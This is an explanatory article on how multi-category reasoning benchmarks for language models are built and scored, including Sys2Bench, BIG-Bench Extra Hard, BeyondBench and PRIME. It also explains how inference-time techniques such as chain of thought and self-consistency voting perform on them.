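# Multi-Category Reasoning Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Built and What They Show About Inference-Time Techniques

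## What a multi-category reasoning suite is

A multi-category reasoning suite is a benchmark made up of tasks that call for different kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and planning. Researchers run the same language models, or the same methods of getting answers out of them, on every task and compare the results. Sys2Bench, which a group at Texas A&M University published in February 2025, has eleven tasks in five categories. Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* that they built it because earlier work had tried such methods only on particular tasks, models and datasets. That left open whether a method that helps with school mathematics helps with anything else.

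### Models, items and scores

A language model is a program that continues text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes it as essentially predicting the next word from the words before it, though the actual unit is the token, roughly a short word or part of one. The user supplies a prompt, which can hold a question, instructions and perhaps a few solved examples. The model then adds one token at a time, each depending on all the text so far, until the answer ends. It never deletes anything, so a mistake in the second line of a calculation is still there when the model writes the third. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) observed that solutions that went off course quickly became unrecoverable. Newer models often write a correction further down, but the mistake remains in the text.

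A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called items, and a fixed rule or program, called the scorer, that marks the answers. Accuracy is the share of items marked correct. The same accuracy can mean different things on different tests, since random guessing scores about 50 percent on yes/no questions but close to zero on multi-step plans. Accuracy also depends on what counts as one item. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, each item has several sub-questions and counts as correct only if all of them are answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6 percent of the sub-questions right and 77.6 percent of the items.

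Inference is the stage at which a trained model answers questions, and inference-time techniques use extra computation at that stage without changing the model. The amount of computation depends largely on how many tokens the model produces. One simple way to have it produce more is to have it write out its intermediate steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems and found that it solved 20.6 percent when it wrote out the solution and 5.2 percent when it gave only the final answer. They also sampled 100 solutions to each problem and had a second trained model pick the most promising one, which raised accuracy about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

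Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, are trained to write long chains of steps before answering. On General365, a suite whose questions need only school-level knowledge, the strongest models averaged roughly 14,000 to 30,000 tokens per answer (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026, *GENERAL365*). Longer answers are not always better, because errors can pile up along the chain (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Reasoning Models*). On HyperLogic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 wrote a median of 52,700 tokens per item and got 45.6 percent of items right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 16,100 and got 74.2 percent. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot show whether either would gain from writing more or less.

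### The five categories, with an item from each

In Sys2Bench's classification, arithmetic reasoning covers word problems that take several calculations in a row. In one problem from GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. GSM8K problems take between two and eight such steps. The difficulty lies in reading the story correctly and putting the steps in order.

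A logical reasoning item states every premise, and the solver only has to draw the conclusion. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a dataset of such items called ProntoQA. One item states that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous, that carnivores are mammals, that mammals are warm-blooded, and a few similar facts. It then says that Fae is a cat and asks whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false. The answer is true, because Fae is a cat, therefore a carnivore, and therefore not herbivorous. The other premises are meant to mislead the solver. It also follows that Fae is a mammal, and then that she is a vertebrate, but neither fact helps answer the question. The GPT-3 models that Saparov and He tested handled single deductions well but sometimes followed the irrelevant branch and never finished the proof. Random guessing gets half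 of these questions right, and a correct label can come from a bad argument, so Saparov and He also translated each written step into formal logic and checked it.

Common-sense reasoning depends on everyday knowledge that the question leaves out. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) presents StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 yes/no questions of this type. To answer the title question, one has to think of asking when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, and then compare the dates. The wording doesn't suggest these steps, whereas "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" would. People scored 87 percent on StrategyQA, so a model that scores below 100 percent may be doing no worse than a person. The best system at the time scored about 66 percent.

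Algorithmic reasoning means searching through many combinations for one that satisfies a set of constraints. The Game of 24 is the usual example. The player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, work through the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

1. 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
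2. 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
3. 4 × 6 = 24.

As a single expression, that is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. A wrong first step can make the puzzle unsolvable. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13, for example, leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot be combined to make 24. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write chains of thought for hard puzzles, about 60 percent of the attempts had already failed after the first step.

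Parashar and colleagues describe the algorithmic category as NP-hard or NP-complete problems, which means roughly that no known method for solving them stays fast as the problem grows. This description fits bin packing, the task of fitting a list of weights into as few bins as possible, better than it fits the Game of 24, the other task in the category. Four numbers allow at most 3,888 sequences of operations, which a short program can try almost instantly. The puzzle is hard for a language model because the model has to search in text, from left to right.

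A planning problem has a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a goal, and the answer is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if that block has nothing on top. It can put the block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. In an item from Valmeekam and colleagues, the red block starts on the blue block and the yellow block starts on the orange block, and the goal is to have the orange block on top of the red block.

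| Action | Blocks afterwards | In the hand |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | red on blue; yellow on orange | nothing |
| Unstack yellow from orange | red on blue; orange | yellow |
| Put down yellow | red on blue; orange; yellow | nothing |
| Pick up orange | red on blue; yellow | orange |
| Stack orange on red | orange on red on blue; yellow | nothing |

No plan is shorter than these four actions, because the hand has to take yellow off orange and let go of it before it can pick up orange. GPT-4's plan had six actions. The two extra ones took red off blue and set it on the table, which was unnecessary but broke no rule, and orange still ended up on red. The scorer accepted the plan because the task required reaching the goal, not using the fewest actions.

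The categories overlap. Yao and colleagues introduce the Game of 24 as a mathematical reasoning challenge, while Parashar and colleagues classify it under algorithms. StrategyQA tests knowledge as well as inference, since answering the laptop question requires some idea of who Aristotle was. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) sorts 24 benchmarks by their dominant demand but notes that many of them need both knowledge and reasoning. Nearly 70 percent of the original problems in General365 carry two or more category labels. *AlgoPilot* (2026), which draws 66 kinds of problem from 13 existing benchmarks, sorts by solving method instead (plain text, code, constraint solving, symbolic planning, optimisation), and there too several methods may solve the same problem. A category name is best read as a description of what the items look like, since only the scores can show whether two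 categories draw on different abilities.

### Suites and single-task leaderboards

A single-task leaderboard ranks systems by their score on one kind of problem, and for some years the problem that mattered most was school mathematics. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a study of small language models, the researchers called GSM8K the gold-standard benchmark for grade-school problems. People took a high score on it as a sign of reasoning in general, for several reasons. Cobbe and colleagues had offered it for "probing the informal reasoning ability" of language models. Solving the problems requires understanding a story as well as calculating, and the calculations are simple enough that a bright middle-school student should manage every one, so a model that failed seemed to lack reasoning rather than knowledge. People had also written each problem individually, which made it harder to succeed by learning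 a template. And the largest models did badly. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated, naively by their own account, that with ordinary training a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80 percent, more than fifty thousand times as many as the largest model they were using.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) suspect in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that evaluation focused so heavily on mathematics, science and coding partly because quantitative answers are easy to check.

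Two years after that extrapolation, TinyGSM reported accuracy above 80 percent with a small model. Training on synthetic problems written in GSM8K's style raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.6 to 68.2 percent, and adding a second model to judge its candidate answers brought it past 80. A system can therefore earn a high GSM8K score by training on problems that look like GSM8K. Valmeekam and colleagues criticized "triumphalism" about the planning abilities of language models, based on good results on tests like GSM8K that in their view involve only shallow reasoning and tell us little about planning. Kazemi and colleagues write more cautiously that it remains unclear how far mathematical skill carries over to other domains.

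A multi-category suite can show whether a model's performance on one kind of reasoning carries over to others. For example, o1 solved 98 percent of the GSM8K problems in Sys2Bench but under 1 percent of the Rubik's Cube scrambles, a gap that its GSM8K score alone would not have revealed. Liu and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the near-perfect scores of leading models on mathematics and physics benchmarks and the 62.8 percent that the best of 26 models reached on General365. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks because they had removed problems that top models solved easily. The low score was therefore partly built in, and it cannot by itself show that mathematical reasoning fails to transfer.

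A benchmark can be called a suite without being broad. Suites range from the eleven tasks of Sys2Bench to the 204 that 450 contributors supplied for the older BIG-Bench, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Sys2Bench has four planning tasks but only one logical task, ProntoQA, so its "logical reasoning" result is a single-task score. ProntoQA tests chains of simple deductions about cats and carnivores, so a low score on it doesn't show that a method is bad at logic in general.

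BIG-Bench and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its harder tasks, came out in 2022. Sys2Bench and Google DeepMind's BIG-Bench Extra Hard came out in February 2025, and General365, from the Chinese company Meituan, followed in April 2026.

The dates matter because benchmarks become less useful over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models. They found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often. In the HyperLogic study, three leading models of 2026 scored between 97 and 100 percent on three of seven earlier logic tests. Many tests that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved. The 2025 experiments on Sys2Bench and its contemporaries used models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and o1. They are evidence of how inference-time techniques differ,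 but not of what models can do in December 2026.

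## How the tasks are chosen, built and scored

Building a suite involves choosing the skills to cover, finding or writing tasks for them, making the items hard enough, removing shortcuts and writing the scorer. Decisions at each stage change what a score means. For example, Google DeepMind built BIG-Bench Extra Hard to fix the faults of BIG-Bench Hard.

### Choosing the skills and the tasks

One way to build a benchmark is to name the categories and then look for datasets that fit them. Parashar and colleagues built Sys2Bench this way, taking ten of its eleven tasks from published work and writing only the bin packing task themselves.

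BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks selected from BIG-Bench's 204. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), the selection removed every task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no score from human raters. It also removed tasks that used any scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match, and tasks on which the best model of the time beat the average human rater.

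Most of these rules are for convenience, since a task with many examples and a simple scoring method is easy to run and gives stable scores. The last rule is about difficulty. It kept only tasks on which models trailed people, so the suite's early results were bound to show that gap.

Kazemi and colleagues later studied the 23 tasks and concluded that doing well on them requires at least eleven broad skills, including deduction, arithmetic, counting, spatial and causal understanding, and a sense of humour. To keep this breadth in Extra Hard, they replaced each old task with a harder one from the same area. They also added skills that the old suite had hardly tested, such as learning a new rule from the prompt, ignoring irrelevant information, and finding a mistake in someone else's reasoning.

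| Task in BIG-Bench Hard | Replacement in Extra Hard | What is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple questions about a small, clean table | Buggy Tables | The solver must first rebuild a large table from a garbled copy and a description of the bug |
| Close a sequence of brackets | Dyck Languages | The solver must find the first mistake in a worked solution to such a problem |
| Calculate with ordinary operations | Multistep Arithmetic | The prompt defines new operations, which the solver must combine in long expressions |
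| Sort words alphabetically | Word Sorting | Some items change the order of the alphabet, and others require finding an error in a sorting procedure |
| Judge simple statements about sport | SportQA | Each item joins several sub-questions that need detailed knowledge |

At least ten of the replacements adapt datasets published by other researchers. Extra Hard has 4,520 questions, with 200 for each task except one, which has 120.

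### What was wrong with BIG-Bench Hard

Random guessing scored too high on BIG-Bench Hard. Eight of its 23 tasks had only two possible answers and another five had at most five, so guessing would average at least (8 × 50 + 5 × 20) ÷ 23, or about 22 percent, even with no correct answers on the other ten tasks. The average score from guessing is called the chance baseline, and a high one narrows the gaps between models' scores. On a two-way task, a model that can solve 40 percent of the items and guesses the rest will score about 70 percent. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has a chance baseline of 8.4 percent overall and zero on seven tasks.

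Some items also had shortcuts that let a solver get the right answer without solving the problem. The geometric shapes task asked the solver to name a shape from a drawing given as text, in which M moves a pen to a point and L draws a straight line to another point. Kazemi and colleagues noticed that whenever the text contained three L commands, the answer was "triangle", so a solver could count the L commands and ignore the coordinates. In the new version, a drawing can contain several shapes, along with lines that belong to none of them, and the solver must identify which of the listed shapes appear.

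The old problems were also short, averaging about 700 characters, and most took only a few steps of reasoning because their writers had aimed them at the models of the time. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent, and developers had stopped including the suite in their reports on new models.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a different kind of fault, in the example solutions for BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmark's makers had published three hand-written solutions per task, which researchers could put in the prompt as example chains of thought. In at least three tasks, one of these solutions contained an error. In one solution, which needs the product of −41 and −3, −41 becomes −61 without explanation, but the result is still given as 123, the correct product for −41. The makers confirmed the errors.

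The errors may not have lowered accuracy much. Schaeffer and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex model deliberately illogical solutions, and it did almost as well as with sound ones. They could afford to test only that one model.

### Making the replacement hard

Kazemi and colleagues call their method semi-adversarial. They picked two strong, fast reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash for general use and an experimental Gemini reasoning model. They ran both models on each task and made the task harder or replaced it until both scored below 70 percent. They mostly looked only at the scores, not at the models' errors, to avoid building the suite around two models' particular weaknesses.

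The original items in the Boolean Expressions task were short expressions such as "(not True) or False", which the solver had to evaluate as true or false. Kazemi and colleagues first tried much longer expressions, but to their surprise the reference model's accuracy stayed high however many clauses they added. They could not tell why from the scores alone. When they read the model's answers, they found that it was writing a line of Python that evaluated the entire expression and printed the result, which works regardless of length.

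They then replaced some of the words "True" and "False" with statements that a Python program cannot evaluate directly, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". They also put five expressions in each item, only one of them true, which lowered the chance baseline from 50 to 20 percent. The new task is harder, but it now tests knowledge of a few facts as well as logic. A model could also still judge each statement itself, replace it with "True" or "False", and run the result in Python.

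Kazemi and colleagues use this episode to explain the main weakness of their method. If their reference model had not used code, they would have stopped at the long expressions, and the task would have been too easy for any model that did use code. The choice of reference models therefore biases the suite towards certain kinds of failure. They add that comparing the reference models with others may be unfair, because they selected the items partly because the reference models got them wrong. They expect this second problem to fade as newer versions of those models come out.

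There is some evidence that the tasks are also hard for models that were not used to build them. In the published scores, OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded 70 percent on five of the 23 tasks and DeepSeek R1 on three. No other non-reference model exceeded 70 percent on any task.

Part of the difficulty comes from length. Inputs in Extra Hard are about six times as long as in the old suite, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote answers about seven times as long. Some models scored below chance. On the new geometric shapes task, DeepSeek R1 got 1.5 percent, while guessing would get 6.2 percent. Kazemi and colleagues checked such cases and found that most of the models had exceeded the length of text they could handle and produced gibberish instead of a final answer. Low scores on these tasks therefore reflect limits on output length as well as on reasoning.

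### Letting a program write the problems

A hard suite can become easier after publication without any model getting better at reasoning. The problems and answers go online, developers train new models on text collected from the internet, and those models may then recall answers they were supposed to work out. Researchers call this contamination. *AlgoBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, lists what can leak: the problem statements, published explanations of how to solve them, and solutions written by earlier models.

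One defence is procedural generation, which means publishing the program that writes the problems and running it afresh for each test. The program takes a few settings that control difficulty, such as the length of a list or the number of deduction steps, and a number called a seed that fixes its random choices. In Extra Hard's BoardgameQA task, players of an imaginary board game follow rules that sometimes conflict. Kazemi and colleagues set an existing program to produce problems for this task that take six, seven or eight steps of deduction.

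The idea is older than Extra Hard. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), from Google DeepMind, generates text versions of thirty algorithms from a standard textbook, with inputs of any size. Two newer suites extend it much further.

#### BeyondBench

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, present 44 tasks in three groups. The easy group has 29 tasks such as adding, sorting and counting. The medium group has five tasks on number sequences, and the hard group has ten tasks such as Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi. The program builds and scores each problem as follows:

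1. It picks settings that suit the model's output limit.
2. It generates a problem from those settings and a seed.
3. It computes the answer. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a conventional solver finds every valid solution, and the program discards any puzzle that has none.
4. It gives the problem to the model and extracts the answer from the reply.
5. It marks the reply correct if the answer is among the valid solutions.

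The third step deals with a common scoring fault. Many puzzles have several solutions, and a scorer that stores only one would reject the others.

The first step checks whether the answer will fit within the model's limit. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, and writing out a move takes about 12 tokens. Eight disks take 255 moves and about 3,060 tokens, and ten disks take 1,023 moves and about 12,276 tokens, not counting any reasoning. If the estimate doesn't fit comfortably within the limit, the program cuts the size by a fifth and tries again. Extra Hard has no such check.

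Srivastava and colleagues argue that contamination is unlikely because they estimate more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible problems for each task and assume that no training set holds more than 10<sup>12</sup> examples. The chance that a new problem is already in the training set is then below 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup>, or one in a thousand.

This argument is weaker for some tasks. For two of the hard ones, the paper reports more than 10<sup>12</sup> problems in one place and more than 10<sup>30</sup> in another. With the smaller figure, the division gives 1, which rules out nothing. Some of the variety is also superficial, because the Tower of Hanoi count includes puzzles that differ only in the letters on the pegs.

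Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the argument covers only exact copies, and they regard learning a general method from similar problems as the ability they want to measure. In slides for the ICLR conference, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) report training five models on BeyondBench's own kinds of problem and then testing them with a different seed. Scores rose by 27 to 38 points on the easy and medium tasks and by 10 to 15 points on the hard ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's score considerably by training it on problems from the generator, and a high score need not mean that the model reasons well about other things. A generator also does not help if everyone uses the same seed. The published experiments all use seed 42, which makes them repeatable but also lets anyone reproduce the problems, so those problems are as exposed as a fixed list would be.

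The study tested 101 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and scores fell steeply as the problems got harder. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 93 percent on the easy group and 59 percent on the hard one. GPT-5 scored highest on the hard group, at 72 percent, and could run code while solving. Without its tools, its average over the three groups dropped from 83.6 to 66.8 percent. As with Boolean Expressions, a task measures something different when the model can use a program to do the work.

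Srivastava and colleagues also report that models scoring more than 90 percent on tests like GSM8K reach only about 50 percent on "equivalent" generated tasks, and they conclude that fixed tests overstate reasoning ability. The evidence for this is thin because they compare scores on the fixed tests with scores on BeyondBench's hard group, which consists of Sudoku and similar puzzles. A model can be worse at Sudoku than at school mathematics without having memorised any school mathematics.

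The results also show that making a puzzle larger does not always make it harder. The models mostly scored 80 to 90 percent on 4×4 Sudoku grids but fell below 10 percent on 9×9 grids. On the Tower of Hanoi, most models with downloadable weights succeeded with up to five disks and failed with six or more. But on cryptarithmetic, where each letter stands for a digit, GPT-OSS improved from 78 to 90 percent as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger cryptarithmetic puzzles may give the solver more structure to work with. A simple known procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size, so extra disks mainly test whether a model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes.

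#### PRIME-Bench

*PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger suite of 86 tasks in 12 categories, with 600 problems per task and 51,600 in all. A third of the problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard. The tasks include 28 sorting algorithms, simulations of simple computers, long division, logic proofs and operating a lift. Models must write out the full sequence of steps, called an execution trace, whereas most suites score only the answer. To sort 64, 34, 25, 12 by bubble sort, for example, a model has to write 34, 64, 25, 12 after the first swap, then 34, 25, 64, 12, and so on until the sixth swap puts the list in order.

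For a sorting task, the generator picks a list length, fills the list with random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and discards lists that are already sorted or take too few steps to sort. It then runs the sorting algorithm to record the correct trace and sets the difficulty level based on the trace's length. Experts checked a random 5 percent of the suite's problems by hand.

Xu and colleagues say that traces in their suite reach over a million steps, which is true of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks (1,048,575 moves). At BeyondBench's estimate of 12 tokens per move, that answer would take about 12.6 million tokens, roughly a hundred times the 128,000-token limit that Srivastava and colleagues expect of future models. Bubble sort traces are much shorter, because the longest lists in the specification have 25 numbers, which take at most 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 comparisons to sort.

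In the main comparison, the group's own method, also called PRIME, raised average accuracy from 26.8 percent with ordinary prompting to 93.8 percent. In this method, one model writes the steps, a second checks each step against the rules, and a third decides whether to go back. On simulating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, accuracy rose from 8.9 to 92.4 percent.

The gain is very large, but it is hard to say what caused it. The same group designed the suite and the method, and the method includes training the models on correct traces, so it is more than an inference-time technique. BeyondBench's experiment showed how much training on a suite's own kinds of problem can help. Xu and colleagues list their evaluation's focus on a single puzzle, N-Queens, as a limitation. In their version, the model only has to place the last queen on a nearly complete board.

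To limit the effect of contamination, *AlgoBench* automatically changes known programming problems so that the old solutions no longer work. The new problems need a different algorithm or a solution with a different running time, so a model that remembers the originals gains little. Each of the 598 variants comes with a brute-force checker, a slow program that tries the possibilities to provide a reference answer.

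### Writing the scorer

Sys2Bench reports accuracy for all eleven tasks, but Parashar and colleagues note that how accuracy is scored differs between categories.

On arithmetic problems, the scorer compares only the model's final answer with the correct one. In the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies, the correct answer is 6, and the steps leading to it don't affect the score. A model therefore gets full credit if it makes two errors that cancel out, but none if its only mistake is in the last division.

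The scorer also has to find the answer in the model's text, which can fail. BIG-Bench Hard used exact matching, which counts a correct answer in the wrong form as wrong. Srivastava and colleagues therefore report separately how often each model followed the required format. In Xu and colleagues' N-Queens experiments, unreadable answers accounted for up to 35 percent of smaller models' errors when the prompt gave little guidance.

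**Reasoning chain.** On ProntoQA, a model has to produce the correct chain of reasoning to get credit. In the example about Fae the cat, a model that answers "true" gets no credit if its reasoning strays into mammals and vertebrates. A score of 30 percent is therefore not worse than guessing, even though the question has only two possible answers, because someone who guesses the answer will almost never guess the whole chain.

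**Stored label.** On StrategyQA, the scorer compares the model's "yes" or "no" with the answer stored in the dataset. The score is therefore accurate only if the stored answer is right, and with softer kinds of reasoning that can be a matter of opinion. In one of the causal questions in Extra Hard, Billy and Suzy arrive in a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector that needs only one person to trigger it. The model has to say whether Billy caused it to go off. Of 25 people, 15 had said yes and 10 had said no, and the original dataset recorded the answer as "yes". Kazemi and colleagues changed it to "ambiguous", so a model that answers "yes" is now marked wrong. They made the same change to all questions on which the two sides were within 20 percentage points of each other.

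Even questions with a strict logical answer can have bad labels. Three experts on causal reasoning reviewed 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, reworded the questions to remove ambiguities, and then changed six of the answers.

**Constraint check.** In bin packing, the *n* items have weights W<sub>1</sub> to W<sub>n</sub>, and each bin has capacity C. If B<sub>j</sub> is the set of items in bin *j*, the task is to make the number of bins *m* as small as possible while obeying these conditions:

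- B<sub>1</sub> ∪ B<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ B<sub>m</sub> = {1, …, n}, so every item is in some bin.
- B<sub>j</sub> ∩ B<sub>k</sub> = ∅ whenever j ≠ k, so no item is in two bins.
- Σ<sub>i∈B<sub>j</sub></sub> W<sub>i</sub> ≤ C for every *j*, so no bin is too heavy.

Suppose items of weight 6, 5, 5 and 4 must be packed into as few bins of capacity 10 as possible. Putting 6 with 4 and 5 with 5 takes two bins. Putting 5 with 4 and the other two items in separate bins takes three, which is valid but not optimal. A program can check that a packing is valid by adding up the weights in each bin. It can also tell that two bins is the minimum here, because the weights add up to 20 and one bin holds only 10. But total weight isn't always enough to find the minimum. Three items of weight 6 add up to 18, less than the capacity of two bins, but they need three bins because no two fit together. In general,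 the scorer needs the true minimum from a conventional solver.

**Plan execution.** In Blocksworld, the scorer can carry out the plan. It starts from the given arrangement, checks that the rules allow each action before applying it, and compares the final arrangement with the goal. In the earlier example, a plan that begins by picking up the orange block fails immediately because the yellow block is on top of it.

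| Task | What the scorer does | What an accuracy of 60 percent means | Can the solver check its answer without the answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Compares the final number with the correct one | 60 percent of the final numbers are right, whatever the working | Partly: it can recheck the sums, but not so easily its reading of the story |
| ProntoQA | Checks the chain of reasoning | 60 percent of the arguments are right | Yes: all the premises are in the question |
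| StrategyQA | Compares "yes" or "no" with a stored label | A little better than guessing | Hardly |
| Bin packing | Checks the packing and the number of bins | 60 percent of the packings are valid and use the fewest bins | Partly: validity is easy to check, the minimum is not |
| Blocksworld | Carries out the plan | 60 percent of the plans reach the goal legally | Yes: the rules and the goal are in the question |

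A score of 60 percent is poor on StrategyQA but may be good on Blocksworld, where a random plan would almost never work.

### Why a scorer is not a verifier

The last column of the table covers verifiers. A verifier is anything a method can use to judge a possible answer or a single step while it is still working on the problem, without access to the correct answer. A scorer runs after the model has finished and may use the correct answer.

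A method can sometimes use a benchmark's scoring code to choose its answer. For example, the code that scores a Blocksworld plan needs only the rules and the goal, so a method could run it on every plan it generates and keep one that works.

A model can't check its StrategyQA answers this way. The scoring program only compares one word with another, but it needs the stored label, and a method that looked at the label would be cheating. To check its "no" to the question about Aristotle and the laptop, a model can recheck when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. It then relies on its own knowledge or a search tool, and on its own sense of which facts matter, and any of these may have caused the original mistake. The question about Billy and the motion detector has no fact to look up, because its label records how 25 people voted.

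Parashar and colleagues note that some inference-time techniques depend on verifiers or other outside models for their strong results, and that common-sense tasks have no verifier. A technique that tries many answers and keeps the best one needs a way to compare them, and how much this helps varies by task. In bin packing, a method can discard any packing that overfills a bin and keep the valid one that uses the fewest bins, but it can't tell whether a better one exists.

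## How the inference-time techniques work

Without an answer key, a technique needs another way to decide which of a model's attempts to keep. Parashar and colleagues compare four techniques. Chain of thought makes one attempt and accepts it. Self-consistency makes several complete attempts and takes a vote. Tree of Thoughts and RAP rate partial solutions and continue from the promising ones. The Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 is a good test case for all four, partly because it has more than one solution. Both (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13) make 24.

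### Chain of thought

The prompt contains a few solved problems with their steps written out, followed by the new problem. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 five solved puzzles. Each solution had three lines, one per operation, and each line ended with the numbers still available. For this puzzle, a good first line is "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)". The model writes three such lines and then the full expression, all in one call. There is no selection step, so that expression is its answer.

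The list of remaining numbers is the model's only record of its progress, so if it copies the list wrongly, every later step starts from the wrong numbers. The more common problem with this puzzle is a dead-end first step such as "4 + 9 = 13", and the examples in the prompt never show backtracking. GPT-4 solved 4 percent of the hard puzzles when it wrote out the steps and 7.3 percent when it gave the expression straight away.

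### Self-consistency

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At 0.8, the temperature Parashar and colleagues used, the same prompt can give a different chain of thought each time.

Self-consistency makes use of this variety. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps:

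1. Write an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Have the model answer it several times, independently.
3. Read off the final answer from each chain, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

Each chain takes one call, and the calls can run at the same time because they don't depend on each other. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question, and Parashar and colleagues sampled five.

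The method assumes that chains can go wrong in many ways and so tend to reach different wrong answers, while correct chains all reach the same one. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the chains that the model assigned higher probability. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM model scored 74.1 percent with the weights and 74.4 percent without them. The model assigned nearly the same probability to all its chains, so the weights carried little information about which were right.

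#### The mathematics of voting

Take a question with two possible answers, and let *p* be the chance that a single chain gets it right. With five chains, the vote is right if three, four or five of them are right:

p<sup>5</sup> + 5p<sup>4</sup>(1 − p) + 10p<sup>3</sup>(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>

If *p* is 0.6, this comes to 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 = 0.68. If *p* is 0.4, it comes to 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.32. Voting moves the probability of a correct answer away from 0.5, and more votes move it further.

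| Chance that one chain is right | 5 chains | 41 chains | As the number grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct votes approaches *p*, and the majority is right if that share is above one half. Voting therefore finds the model's most frequent answer, which may not be correct.

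The number of votes needed to identify the most frequent answer depends on the margin, the gap between that answer's probability and the runner-up's. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower limit on the chance that the vote returns the most frequent answer. With *A* possible answers, *K* votes and a margin of γ, the chance is at least 1 − (A − 1)e<sup>−Kγ²/2</sup>. For two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2, and 150 votes give at least a 95 percent chance. With a margin of 0.1, the same guarantee takes 600 votes.

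A benchmark contains questions with many different values of *p*, so adding votes can first raise the overall score and then lower it. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 0.45 chance on the other half. One chain per question gives an average accuracy of 67.5 percent, and five give 69.9 percent, because the easier half gains more than the harder half loses. With 41 chains the average falls to about 63 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as more are added. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports this rise and fall for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions in high-school physics. As votes were added, accuracy kept rising on the easy questions and kept falling on the hard ones.

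#### When wrong answers scatter

When a question has two possible answers, all the wrong votes go to the same one, so the correct answer needs more than half the votes to win. On an arithmetic problem, the wrong votes can be split among many numbers, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any single wrong answer.

If each chain has a 30 percent chance of being right (*p* = 0.3), a vote of five chains on a yes/no question is right 16 percent of the time. If the wrong chains never agree with each other, two correct votes are enough to win, and five chains produce at least two 47 percent of the time. When exactly one chain is right, all five answers differ, and a random pick among them succeeds one time in five, which brings the total to 54 percent. Whether voting helps or hurts this model therefore depends on how its errors are spread across the wrong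 answers.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. PaLM gained 17.9 points on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers, and 6.3 points on StrategyQA, where they are "yes" or "no". PaLM also had less room to improve on StrategyQA, where it already scored 75.3 percent, against 56.5 percent on GSM8K.

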